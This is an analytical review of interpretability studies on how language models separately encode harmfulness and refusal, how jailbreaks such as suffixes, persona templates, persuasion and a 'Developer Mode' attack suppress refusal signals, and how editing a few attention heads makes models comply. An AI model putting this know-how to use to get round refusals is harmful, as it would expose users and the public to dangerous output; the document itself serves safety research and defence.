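In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to treating activations at the end of the prompt as a measure of harmfulness. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the tokens that start the assistant's turn.

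They looked at both because models refuse less when the template tokens after the message are missing. Without those tokens, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form after the model has processed the user's words.

The team then used cases in which harm and refusal come apart. At each position they computed the average state $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ of harmful requests that the model refused, and the average state $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ of harmless requests that it answered. A new state $h$ gets the score

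$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}})$$

where cos is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. A positive score puts the request nearer to the refused harmful group. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama-3 8B, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a term from finance.

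At the end of the user's message, harmful requests scored as harmful on average and harmless ones as harmless, whether the model answered or refused. At the last assistant-start token, the score instead matched the model's behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at neighbouring positions, only the end of the message separated requests by harmfulness in all three models.

### The steering test

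These scores are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues turned them into directions that they added to the residual stream. They took the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's message and the refusal direction from the last assistant-start token. In Llama-3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests raised the refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100%. Because both directions cause refusals, this experiment does not distinguish between them.

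To separate them, the team changed the task so that a harmful request calls for agreement. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The normal answer for a harmless request is "No". A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change this answer to "Certainly", while one that only pushes the model towards words of refusal should leave it at "No".

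Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In the reverse test, on harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This experiment is the best single piece of evidence that the two signals are distinct, but its two arms differed in which tokens the team targeted as well as in which direction they added. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token of the prompt, including the assistant-start tokens. They also had to reword the question for some models, which otherwise answered the original request instead.

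The harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction at causing refusals in Llama-2 7B and Qwen2 7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a harmfulness signal is sometimes not enough to cause refusal. If so, an attack could prevent refusal without removing the harmfulness signal.

"Harmfulness" also covers several signals. In Qwen2 7B, subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests of that category produced "No" in 100% of cases. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in 32%, and subtracting an average over all categories in 52%. A study that measures one average harmfulness direction could therefore miss a category-specific signal that is still present. The refusal directions for different categories were much more alike than the harmfulness directions.

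### Which signal each attack lowers

Zhao and colleagues applied their scores to three kinds of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes, role-play and similar templates, and persuasion, which rewords the request using rhetorical techniques. They averaged each score over all layers at each position. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score often stayed high. With persuasion, the harm score sometimes fell below zero.

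The harm score persists under a suffix attack. This is informative because the score is read at the last token of the user's message, which belongs to the suffix, so the signal could have disappeared there.

The team also used the harm score as a detector, flagging any prompt with a positive score. The share of prompts flagged shows how often the signal remained. The last column covers harmful requests that the models answered without any attack.

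| Model | Suffix | Template | Persuasion | Plain request, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

In the Llama models, the harm signal remained in nearly every successful suffix and template attack but in far fewer persuasion attacks. In Qwen2 7B, templates removed it about half the time. The signal can also be missing without a jailbreak. When Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B answered plain harmful requests, more than 40% of those requests scored as harmless (last column).

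*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division with different attacks. It measured the signals at the same two positions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using DAN (a persona template), PAIR, and CodeAttack (which disguises a request as a programming task). At layer 27 of the Llama model, DAN lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. CodeAttack lowered both, so its prompts lay close to benign ones. PAIR pushed the harmfulness signal below its level on benign prompts but left the refusal signal active. In the Qwen model, CodeAttack prompts again lay close to benign ones, but both signals stayed moderate to high under DAN and PAIR.

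The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with any account in which jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal, because these attacks succeeded. The choice of layer is one possible explanation. Yeo and colleagues found that the refusal direction worked best in Llama 3.1 8B when they took it from layer 11, and a direction from layer 27 may have less effect on the answer.

Unlike suffixes, PAIR and persuasion change the request itself, often making it vaguer or more educational in tone. If the new version is less harmful, a lower harmfulness signal is partly accurate. Researchers could check this by having people rate the harmfulness of the reworded requests and comparing signals only between prompts with similar ratings.

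### How harm features feed refusal features

The studies described so far measure the harm and refusal signals but do not show how one leads to the other. Yeo and colleagues examined that link in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using features from sparse autoencoders. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they picked 20 features that were close to the refusal direction and had a large estimated effect on refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets, and they called these refusal features. They called the rest, which were specific to some categories, harm features.

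They then set the harm features to minus three times their normal activation and measured the refusal features on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. The same edit to a random set of 100 times as many features lowered them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Editing the harm features also lowered the probability that the answer would begin with "I", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

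So the harm features help activate the refusal features, though the size of the effect is hard to interpret. A feature's activation is normally zero or positive, so setting it to a negative value does more than remove the feature. Removing the harm features would probably have a smaller effect.

To see how attacks affect this link, the team took harmful requests that an attacker had reworded to look innocent and had GPT-4o restore the openly harmful wording. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version but answered the disguised one. In Llama, the disguise lowered the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, it lowered the refusal features by 73% and the harm features by 49%. When the model refused both versions, the refusal features fell by only 10% in Llama and 18% in Gemma.

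In Llama, most of the harm-related activity remained, but the refusal features still weakened. In Gemma, both fell, and most of the drop in harm features occurred on the final template tokens. At those positions, harm and refusal features may not be meaningfully distinct.

The Llama result and the finding that persuasion and PAIR often lower the harmfulness signal come from different measurements, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Many of the harm features respond to particular words, such as the name of a weapon, and can stay active as long as the word remains in the prompt. The score that Zhao and colleagues use depends on the model's internal state at the end of the message. A reworded prompt that keeps the dangerous word could therefore leave the harm features active and still get a low harmfulness score.

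Yeo and colleagues also tested readable suffixes that present the request as, for example, fictional or satirical. These lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. The request came before the suffix, so the suffix could not change the harm features on the request's words. It must have either stopped the final tokens from picking up the harm information or counteracted that information there.

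The team then added one suffix a word at a time. In their Gemma example, the refusal features dropped sharply at "fictional", and after that word, suppressing the harm features made much less additional difference. They take this as a sign that such words affect the refusal features in much the same way as suppressing the harm features. But once a suffix has reduced the refusal features to a low level, by whatever route, no further edit can reduce them by much.

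*JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that changes in a model's representation of harm correlate with changes in the activity of key circuits, across five models and seven attack strategies. The correlation does not establish which change causes the other.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Lin and colleagues looked for a pattern that holds across many prompts, as did Ball and colleagues, who report a fall in perceived harmfulness. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead look for the smallest internal change that makes a given jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, patches parts of the model's run on the plain request into the jailbroken run.

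The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first stretches or shrinks the sequence of tokens in the plain request to match the jailbreak. Each patch then changes a single token position along the direction $v$ of a single autoencoder feature. For position $i$, LOCA estimates the effect of a patch as

$$d(i, v) = \big[\nabla_{h_i} \text{KL}(p_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, p_{\text{jailbreak}})^{\top} v\big]\,\big[(h^{\text{plain}}_{i} - h_i)^{\top} v\big]$$

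LOCA estimates the effect of each patch with the gradient approximation from edge attribution patching, applied along $v$ to the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions for the first word. It makes the patch with the most negative estimate, recalculates everything and repeats. Earlier methods averaged over tokens. They also chose all their features at once, which ignores how one patch changes the effect of the next.

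Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on successful attacks from a collection of 35 jailbreak methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight patches in the early layers restored the first word of the refusal on average. Gemma 2 2B needed about 12 patches by layer 10, Qwen 3 8B about 10 by layer 22, and Gemma 3 27B about 9 from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 patches.

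In early layers of the Llama model, LOCA mostly patched tokens in the user's message, but by layer 15 the patches had shifted towards template tokens and punctuation. This fits the idea that the model evaluates the request at the tokens of the user's message and gathers the result at the end of the prompt, where it can affect the answer.

In one example, an attack told Llama 3.1 8B that it was in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. At layer 11, two patches restored the refusal. The first, on one of the assistant-start tokens, strengthened a feature that is usually active there after harmful requests. The second, on a punctuation mark, weakened a feature that is usually active after requests for computer code. The attack therefore seems to have both weakened a sign of harm and added a sign of a harmless task.

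It is unclear whether the first feature represents harm or refusal, because it is active on a token that refusals tend to follow. The explanation at layer 3 was harder to interpret. The last of its five patches strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, yet the model went back to refusing. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the first word matches. This test fails when the two answers already begin with the same word, as they did in 10% of the Llama pairs. In a check on 50 Llama prompts, a classifier that judged whole answers also found fewer harmful answers with LOCA than with the earlier methods.

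LOCA worked about as well when the researchers matched tokens in the two messages at random. They suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information. If so, the patches may add a general signal of harm without reversing the attack's specific effect. LOCA also searches every feature at every position, so it could find an edit that restores refusal by changing something the attack didn't affect. The results therefore show that a few patches can restore refusal, but those patches may not identify what caused the jailbreak.

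### Training the two signals together

If some attacks leave harmfulness intact and break its link to refusal, then strengthening the link should make those attacks fail. It should help much less when no harmfulness signal forms. HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, provides a test of this. During fine-tuning on harmful prompts they add the penalty

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

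Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's states and the two directions, and $m$ is a target level. The penalty disappears once both signals reach the target. On harmless prompts, a matching penalty discourages both signals. The model is also trained to imitate ordinary refusals, and another term keeps its answers to benign prompts close to its original answers.

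Chua and colleagues apply a similar penalty while the model writes its answer, because they found harm-related signals there too. Over the first 32 tokens of a jailbroken answer, the states under DAN and PAIR were close to those for ordinary harmful prompts, while CodeAttack gave a weaker signal. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it. But the text at those positions is harmful, so a direction that only tracks the topic would respond the same way. The refusal signal was also high, even though the model was complying. Chua and colleagues argue that this signal arrives too late to change the course of the answer.

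Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with HARC lowered the attack success rate of PAIR from 47.0% to 6.0% and that of a persuasion attack from 65.5% to 1.0%. CodeAttack's rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. For the Qwen model, PAIR's rate similarly fell from 74.8% to 14.0%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 41.7% to 34.0%. This difference would be expected from the separation of the two signals, since CodeAttack prompts produced little of either signal for the training to use.

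Comparing HARC with ordinary fine-tuning gave mixed results. Chua and colleagues trained another copy of each model on the same data to imitate refusals, without the extra penalties. In Llama, this imitation training reduced PAIR's success rate to 4.7%, slightly below the rate with HARC. Averaged over four attacks, the success rate was lower with HARC, at 9.2% compared with 15.7%. However, most of that advantage came from CodeAttack, the attack against which the coupling was supposed to help least, because imitation training had made the model more vulnerable to it than before. HARC's clearer benefit in Llama was that the model wrongly refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts in one test set, compared with 23.9% after imitation training.

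The penalty rewards the model for having both signals on harmful prompts, but no term makes one depend on the other, so the model could learn to raise each separately. The two directions did become more alike in the trained layers, but this is indirect evidence of a link. A direct test would raise the harmfulness signal alone in the fine-tuned model and measure whether refusals increase more than they did before fine-tuning. The results are compatible with separate signals for harm and refusal, but they are not strong evidence that a broken link between them explains the original jailbreaks.

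### What a probe can show

Much of the evidence above comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the prompt from the model's internal state. The projections and similarity scores work the same way. A successful probe shows that the information is available but doesn't show that later layers use it. For example, a model could represent the topic of bombs so that it can write about them, and a probe could predict harmfulness from that topic even if refusal depended on something else.

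Yeo and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream to separate openly harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to disguised prompts that had jailbroken the model. In Llama, the probe labelled 97% of the disguised prompts harmful, but a control probe that used random features labelled 99% of them harmful. The labels alone therefore give little indication of what either probe detected, so they are weak evidence that information about harm survives the jailbreak.

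A probe's accuracy also depends on the examples used to build it. The harm detector of Zhao and colleagues did well on jailbreaks but poorly on a set of prompts from a different source. With Qwen2 7B, it detected only 20% to 51% of the harmful prompts in that set, depending on the category. After the team added about 50 examples from the relevant category, it detected 83% to 95%. A low harm score on a jailbreak prompt can therefore mean either that the harm signal is gone or that the prompt is unlike the examples used to build the probe.

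The studies also mean different things by harmfulness:

- Lin and colleagues use the main differences between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the input, where refusal may account for much of the difference.
- Zhao and colleagues use the state at the end of the user's message, and check with interventions that it affects the model's judgement.
- Yeo and colleagues choose features that lie near the refusal direction. A harm feature with no connection to refusal would never enter their set.
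- Chua and colleagues compare harmful and harmless prompts from two separate datasets, which may also differ in style.

Measurements of refusal have the same problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* selects refusal features by how much more often they are active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. This method would select a feature for harm as easily as one for refusal.

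Because the studies differ in these ways, the findings they share deserve the most weight. In Llama models, persona templates tend to lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's message in place, and Zhao and colleagues find the same for optimised suffixes. Rewording lowers the harmfulness signal at that position more often, though features for individual dangerous words may stay active. Results for Qwen and Gemma are more mixed. A model can therefore contain a clear harm signal at one position and almost none at the position that determines its first word, so the path between them is the natural place to look for an attack's effect.

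## Which attention heads are suppressed and which stay active

If evidence of harm is present at the request's tokens but missing where the answer begins, some attention heads have probably stopped carrying it there. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, so researchers first had to find the ones that refusal depends on.

### Finding the heads by ablation

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablated heads one at a time in two ways. The first shrinks the matrix that determines what a head copies, so the head writes almost nothing. The second, which they call undifferentiated attention, shrinks a matrix that determines where the head attends. The head's attention scores become nearly equal, so at position $i$ it gives every token so far a weight of about $1/i$. It still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over those tokens.

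For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, the importance score (Ships, for "safety head important score") is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the head:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the complete model. As with other scores based on KL divergence, a high value doesn't show which way the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from them probably leads towards compliance. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes Ships as the drop in the probability of refusal, which would have a direction, but this is not the original definition.

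The team checked the scores by ablating the top-scoring head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters, then letting the model write 128 tokens and judging the answer. When they ablated the head using undifferentiated attention, the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2 7B and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama.

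In this experiment, the team chose a head separately for each request and tested it on that same request. They then looked for heads that matter across a whole dataset. They recorded the top-layer state for every harmful request, used singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns in these states, and repeated this with one head ablated. The head's score is the sum of the angles between the two sets of patterns. Ablating the highest-scoring head raised the attack success rate to 0.72, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on picking a new head for each request. A greedy search called Sahara, which adds heads one by one, found groups whose ablation weakened refusal further.

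Making a safety head attend evenly across tokens consistently weakened refusal more than shrinking the head's output did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads mainly extract features from the prompt. But if refusal weakened only because the model missed those features, silencing the head should weaken it about as much as averaging the head's input. Perhaps the averaged output itself pushes the model away from refusing. If so, attack text could have a similar effect by changing what the head attends to.

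Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also find, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, that safety depends mainly on a small subset of heads. Both papers start by ablating heads to find the ones necessary for refusal, but attacks might work without affecting those heads.

### Turning a safety probe into words

He, Wang and colleagues compared seven jailbreak methods in five models to see what attacks do to such heads (*JailbreakScope*, 2026; first circulated as *JailbreakLens*). They first trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using 200 harmful requests and harmless counterparts that GPT-4 wrote. For example, a request about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. In Llama-2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate on held-out prompts from around layer 10.

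Each probe gives a direction $v$ that points from harmful to harmless. To find out what this direction means for the answer, the team looked for the words whose output vectors $u_w$ lie furthest along it and furthest against it:

$$w_+ = \arg\max_w\, v^{\top} u_w, \qquad w_- = \arg\max_w\, (-v)^{\top} u_w$$

For two of the three types of probe, the top words made sense, such as "Sure" and "certain" at the harmless end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the harmful end. The linear probe was slightly more accurate than the other two, but its top words were mostly fragments with no clear meaning.

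He and colleagues then scored each component $k$ by how much its output $o_k$ favours the refusing word over the agreeing one:

$$\text{refusal score}_k = (u_{w_-} - u_{w_+})^{\top} o_k$$

Each component's score is its direct contribution to the logit difference between two words taken from the probe. The researchers sorted the scores and cut at the largest gap to decide how many components counted as important. In Llama-2 7B, this left one refusal head (head 14 in layer 21) and one affirmation head (head 4 in layer 26). The refusal head promotes words such as "sorry" on harmful requests and greetings such as "Hello" on harmless ones. The same two heads ranked highest in Vicuna 7B, and the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna also shared their top heads. Zhou and colleagues similarly found overlapping safety heads in models with a common base.

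The important components all appeared late in the network, from about layer 20 onward in Llama-2 7B. This is partly because the method measures direct contributions, which leaves out early heads that act through later components.

### Late refusal heads under seven attacks

The table below gives the refusal head's activity in each model, scaled so that its average on plain harmful requests is 1. GCG searches for a suffix to add to the request, and PAIR rewords the request automatically. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz evolve readable templates from earlier ones, and DeepInception nests the request in layers of fiction. ReNeLLM rewords the request and hides it in a task such as filling in a table, while CodeChameleon encrypts it inside a programming problem.

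| Prompt | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
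| DeepInception | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal. Their numbers support something weaker. In 8 of the 35 combinations, the refusal head kept at least 98% of its usual activity, and in Llama-2 7B neither GCG nor PAIR weakened it at all. The paper itself notes that GCG caused no decrease there. DeepInception does fit the claim in that model, at 0.10. (A sentence in the paper gives 0.9997 for it, but this looks like a misprint for the 0.0997 in the table.)

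In Llama-3 8B, the refusal head is more than half as active on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, so it can't be responding to harm alone. Three of the attacks reduce its activity below its level on harmless prompts.

Jailbreaks can also make heads more active. In Llama-2 7B, the affirmation head is almost inactive on plain harmful requests, but five of the seven attacks raise its activity to at least 98% of its level on harmless prompts. GCG and PAIR are among the five, so in that model they seem to overcome the late refusal head without weakening it. AutoDAN is harder to explain because some of its prompts get harmful answers even though it lowers the refusal head only to 0.76 and leaves the affirmation head at 0.02.

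### What the heads do while the model writes

The scores in the table don't show how the heads behave later in the answer. In some jailbroken answers, the model first refuses with an apology, then writes "However" and gives the instructions. He et al. therefore also tracked the heads and the probe score token by token as Llama-2 7B wrote its answers.

On a plain harmful request, the refusal head was very active over the first tokens, while the affirmation head was suppressed. In a DeepInception example, the refusal head never became strongly active, and the model's state stayed on the harmless side throughout, much as it does for a harmless prompt. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strong at first and the model began with a refusal. The head's activity then faded, the state stopped pointing towards refusal, and the model began to answer. This could explain AutoDAN's odd scores,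 since a measurement taken before the first word would reflect the initial refusal but not the later answer.

The traces come from one representative prompt per method, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also don't establish whether the refusal ends because the refusal head fades. Once the model has written "However", the text itself makes continued refusal less likely, so the head may fade because the refusal has already ended.

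Decoding the states layer by layer gave a similar range of results. In one GCG example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the most likely words, and "Sure" became more likely than "Sorry" only in the last few layers. Some PAIR prompts decoded to refusal words through the last layer. DeepInception prompts decoded to words related to the task, with no refusal words.

He and colleagues also report that the probes classify most attacked prompts as harmless in roughly the first 10 layers, which they interpret as a sign that attacks deceive the model early on. But the probes only become reliable at around layer 10, so earlier "harmless" labels may reflect probe error more than anything about the prompts.

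Across prompts, a larger shift in the two heads went with a more harmless probe score, with correlations from 0.64 in Vicuna 7B to 0.79 in Llama-2 7B. Some correlation is built into the method, because the refusing and agreeing words come from the probe's direction and the heads write into the same residual stream that the probe reads. However, answers that began with a refusal had more harmful probe scores than direct answers with the same shift in the heads.

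### Tracing the refusal direction back through earlier heads

Yin and colleagues looked for heads that act before the refusal direction is fully formed. They took the direction $r$ from layer 12 of Llama-3 8B and layer 14 of Llama-2 7B, where it controlled refusal best, and worked out which earlier signals would contribute to it.

They could do this because a head's copying step is linear. If a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$, then

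$$r^{\top} y = r^{\top} W x = (W^{\top} r)^{\top} x$$

The vector $W^{\top} r$ gives the input direction the head must read from to write along $r$. For example, suppose a head doubles the first coordinate of its input and writes the result to the second, and $r = (0, 1)$. Then $W^{\top} r = (2, 0)$, and an input with 3 in its first coordinate gives an output of 6 along $r$.

A head's copying matrix is the product of two smaller ones. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a short vector from the stream, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it back. Going from layer $l$ to the layer before, the team computed

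$$r_v^{(l,h)} = W_O^{\top}\, r^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h W_V^{\top}\, r_v^{(l,h)}$$

and repeated this down to the first layer. The vector $r_v^{(l,h)}$ serves as head $h$'s own refusal direction. They scored a head by projecting its output at the end of the prompt onto this vector.

An early head's output can stay in the residual stream and reach layer 12 without any other head copying it. The paper's algorithm drops this direct route at each step because it sums only over the heads. In the lowest layers, $r^{(l)}$ therefore represents only signals that pass through a head at every layer on the way up. The algorithm also leaves out the normalisation steps and the MLPs. A low score for an early head is thus weaker evidence about its effect on refusal than a low score for a head just below layer 12.

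### Suppressed, strengthened and stable heads

The filtering left 378 pairs for Llama-2 7B and 176 for Llama-3 8B. These pairs came from attacks that included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and prompts with many examples of compliance. Yin and colleagues took their benign prompts from a general set of instructions.

They sorted the heads in two stages with the overlap coefficient:

1. They kept a head only if its scores on plain harmful and benign prompts overlapped by less than 0.5.
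2. They compared the head's scores on plain harmful and attacked prompts. If these overlapped by more than 0.5, they counted the head as stable. Otherwise they counted it as suppressed if its mean score was lower under attack, or strengthened if it was higher.

| Model | Heads analysed | Stable | Suppressed | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2 7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

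In Llama-3 8B, about two thirds of the heads that distinguish harmful from benign prompts keep roughly the same scores when a jailbreak succeeds. This is good evidence that attacks do not eliminate the model's response to harm. Over 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, and most of the strengthened heads are in layers 5 to 12.

The exact counts are not very meaningful because they depend heavily on the cut-off. Yin and colleagues consider the sorting stable for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6, but over that range the number of suppressed heads rises from 7 to 45 in Llama-3 8B and from 8 to 40 in Llama-2 7B. The heads seem to differ by degree, with no clear gaps between the groups. Which heads fall into each group also depends somewhat on how much the researchers smooth the distributions, more so for the suppressed heads than for the strengthened ones. The ranking of heads by overlap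 changes much less.

### Which part of the prompt changes the heads

A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so Yin and colleagues could divide its score among the tokens it reads. The contribution of token $k$ is

$$z_k = A_k\, \frac{r_v^{\top} v_k - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

Here $A_k$ is the attention weight that the last position gives to token $k$, and $v_k$ is what the head extracts from that token. $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation on benign prompts. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the tokens' contributions add up to the head's total score, so the team could sum the contributions from the request and the attack text separately.

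The earlier invented head, whose standardised score fell from 4 to 1 under attack, shows how this can separate two causes of a fall. In the first case, the head gives a quarter of its attention to the request and the rest to attack text that looks like ordinary benign text. The request contributes $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ and the attack text contributes nothing, so the score falls only because the head attends less to the request. In the second case, the head gives half its attention to the request and half to attack text with a value of −2. The contributions are 2 and −1, which also add up to 1, but part of the fall now comes from the attack text's negative contribution.

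The attack text contributed a median of about −1.5 to the suppressed heads, so their suppression can't be explained only by their reading less of the request. It contributed about +1.5 to the strengthened heads. The request's own tokens contributed about the same to both types, with medians within 0.15 of zero. Yin and colleagues conclude that the attack text suppresses one group of heads and leaves the response to harmful meaning intact.

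"Negative" here means below the average for benign text, not necessarily a push against refusal. The sum also doesn't separate how much a head attends to the attack text from what it copies from that text. The attack text could gain its influence by attracting attention, by carrying unusual content, or both.

Yin and colleagues describe the strengthened heads as a source of "robust harmful features", internal signals of harm that the attack fails to remove. But they attribute the heads' increased activity mostly to the attack text, and the request's median contribution is close to zero. The heads may therefore be responding to signs of a jailbreak, such as a persona without rules, whatever the request says. Researchers could test this by putting harmless requests into the same attack text and checking whether the heads are just as active.

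### Editing the suppressed heads

Yin and colleagues tested whether suppression can cause compliance. They gave the models plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused, and subtracted a fixed multiple of $r_v$ from the output of each chosen head. They increased the number of edited heads step by step.

| Model | Attack success rate, 8 suppressed heads | All suppressed heads | Same number of random heads |
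|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% |

The rise was sudden. In one example, Llama-3 8B still refused after the team edited four heads but answered after they edited a fifth. The answers stayed coherent and on topic, though the team did not run a full set of capability tests.

It's tempting to read this as a replay of what a jailbreak does, but the edit is stronger than that. The head's output passes through $W_O$ on its way into the stream, so subtracting $\alpha r_v$ changes the stream by $-\alpha W_O W_O^{\top} r^{(l)}$. The component of this change along $r^{(l)}$ has the size

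$$-\alpha\, \lVert W_O^{\top} r^{(l)} \rVert^2$$

where this takes $r^{(l)}$ to have length one. The value can never be positive. Whatever the head was writing before, the edit pushes the stream away from the traced refusal direction. It doesn't set the head's output to the level that it has in a jailbroken run, and it could push well past that level.

The result therefore shows one way to make a model comply, but real attacks may work differently. A more direct test would patch the suppressed heads' actual outputs from the plain run into the jailbroken run, and vice versa.

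The random heads are a useful control because their edits also push against refusal, each along the head's own $r_v$, but mostly fail. The choice of heads clearly matters, but it's less clear why. Most of the suppressed heads are in the first few layers, where the effect of an edit can grow through many later layers, and some heads may receive a larger push. A stricter comparison would use random heads from the same layers, with pushes of equal size.

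The bottleneck also appears to involve many more heads in a larger model. In Llama-3 70B, the team found 62 suppressed heads, but editing eight of them raised the attack success rate only from 6% to about 7%. They had to edit about 40 to pass 95%. These figures are rough, because the team tested only 50 requests and classified the heads using 40 successful attack pairs. They still suggest that "a handful of heads" describes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models better than it describes large ones.

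### How much of the signal remains

Yin and colleagues measured the activity that remained in the middle layers by averaging the absolute activity of the heads there. They then suppressed the strengthened heads during the attack to see how much of that activity depended on them.

| Model | Plain harmful request | Under attack | Under attack, strengthened heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
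| Llama-3 8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

In Llama-2 7B, the attack removed 44% of the activity. Suppressing the strengthened heads removed only 18% of what remained. "Robust" overstates how well the signal survives in this model. The word fits Llama-3 8B better, where the attack removed 28%, and Llama-3 70B, where it removed 11%.

The measure also uses absolute values, so a head counts as active whether it writes strongly for or against refusal. The comparison has no benign condition, so some of the 0.222 in Llama-2 7B could be activity that any ordinary prompt would produce. The remaining activity fell when the team suppressed the strengthened heads, so those heads contribute to it, but most of it comes from somewhere else.

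### Early heads, late heads and the missing MLPs

In Llama-2 7B, Yin and colleagues analysed attention heads in layers 0 to 14, while the refusal and affirmation heads that He and colleagues found are in layers 21 and 26, so neither study can confirm or refute the other's findings about specific heads.

The two sets of heads could belong to one chain. Attack text would suppress the early heads, less refusal signal would build up in the middle layers, and the late refusal head would then write less towards "sorry". The DeepInception results fit this, but the GCG and PAIR results in Llama-2 7B don't, because the late refusal head stays fully active. Since Yin and colleagues pooled results across attack methods, it's unclear whether GCG and PAIR suppress the early heads as much as the other attacks. Scoring both sets of heads on the same prompts, separately for each attack, would help settle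 this.

Such a chain would also pass through the MLPs, which Yin and colleagues left out. They argue that heads route information while MLPs mostly store facts, and that the nonlinear steps in an MLP rule out the exact tracing they used for heads. They also note that editing a few heads is enough to change the answer. But the MLPs may still matter, because an edit to a head in layer 2 affects the answer partly through every later MLP, and one of those MLPs could turn the harm signal into refusal. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and estimate that MLPs hold 60% to 70% of a model's parameters.

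He and colleagues measured MLPs only by their direct effect on the output words. In Llama-2 7B, the MLP in layer 22 contributed most to affirmation on harmless prompts. Most attacks lowered this MLP's contribution to refusal, ReNeLLM most of all, but under AutoDAN and GPTFuzz it still pushed the output towards refusal. Attacks therefore differ in their effects on MLPs as well as on heads.

### Using the remaining signal to detect attacks

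The remaining signal may help catch harmful prompts that the model would answer. Yin and colleagues built a detector that measures many model components along the refusal direction before the model writes anything. It keeps the components that separate harmful from benign prompts well, averages the highest standardised scores, and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold.

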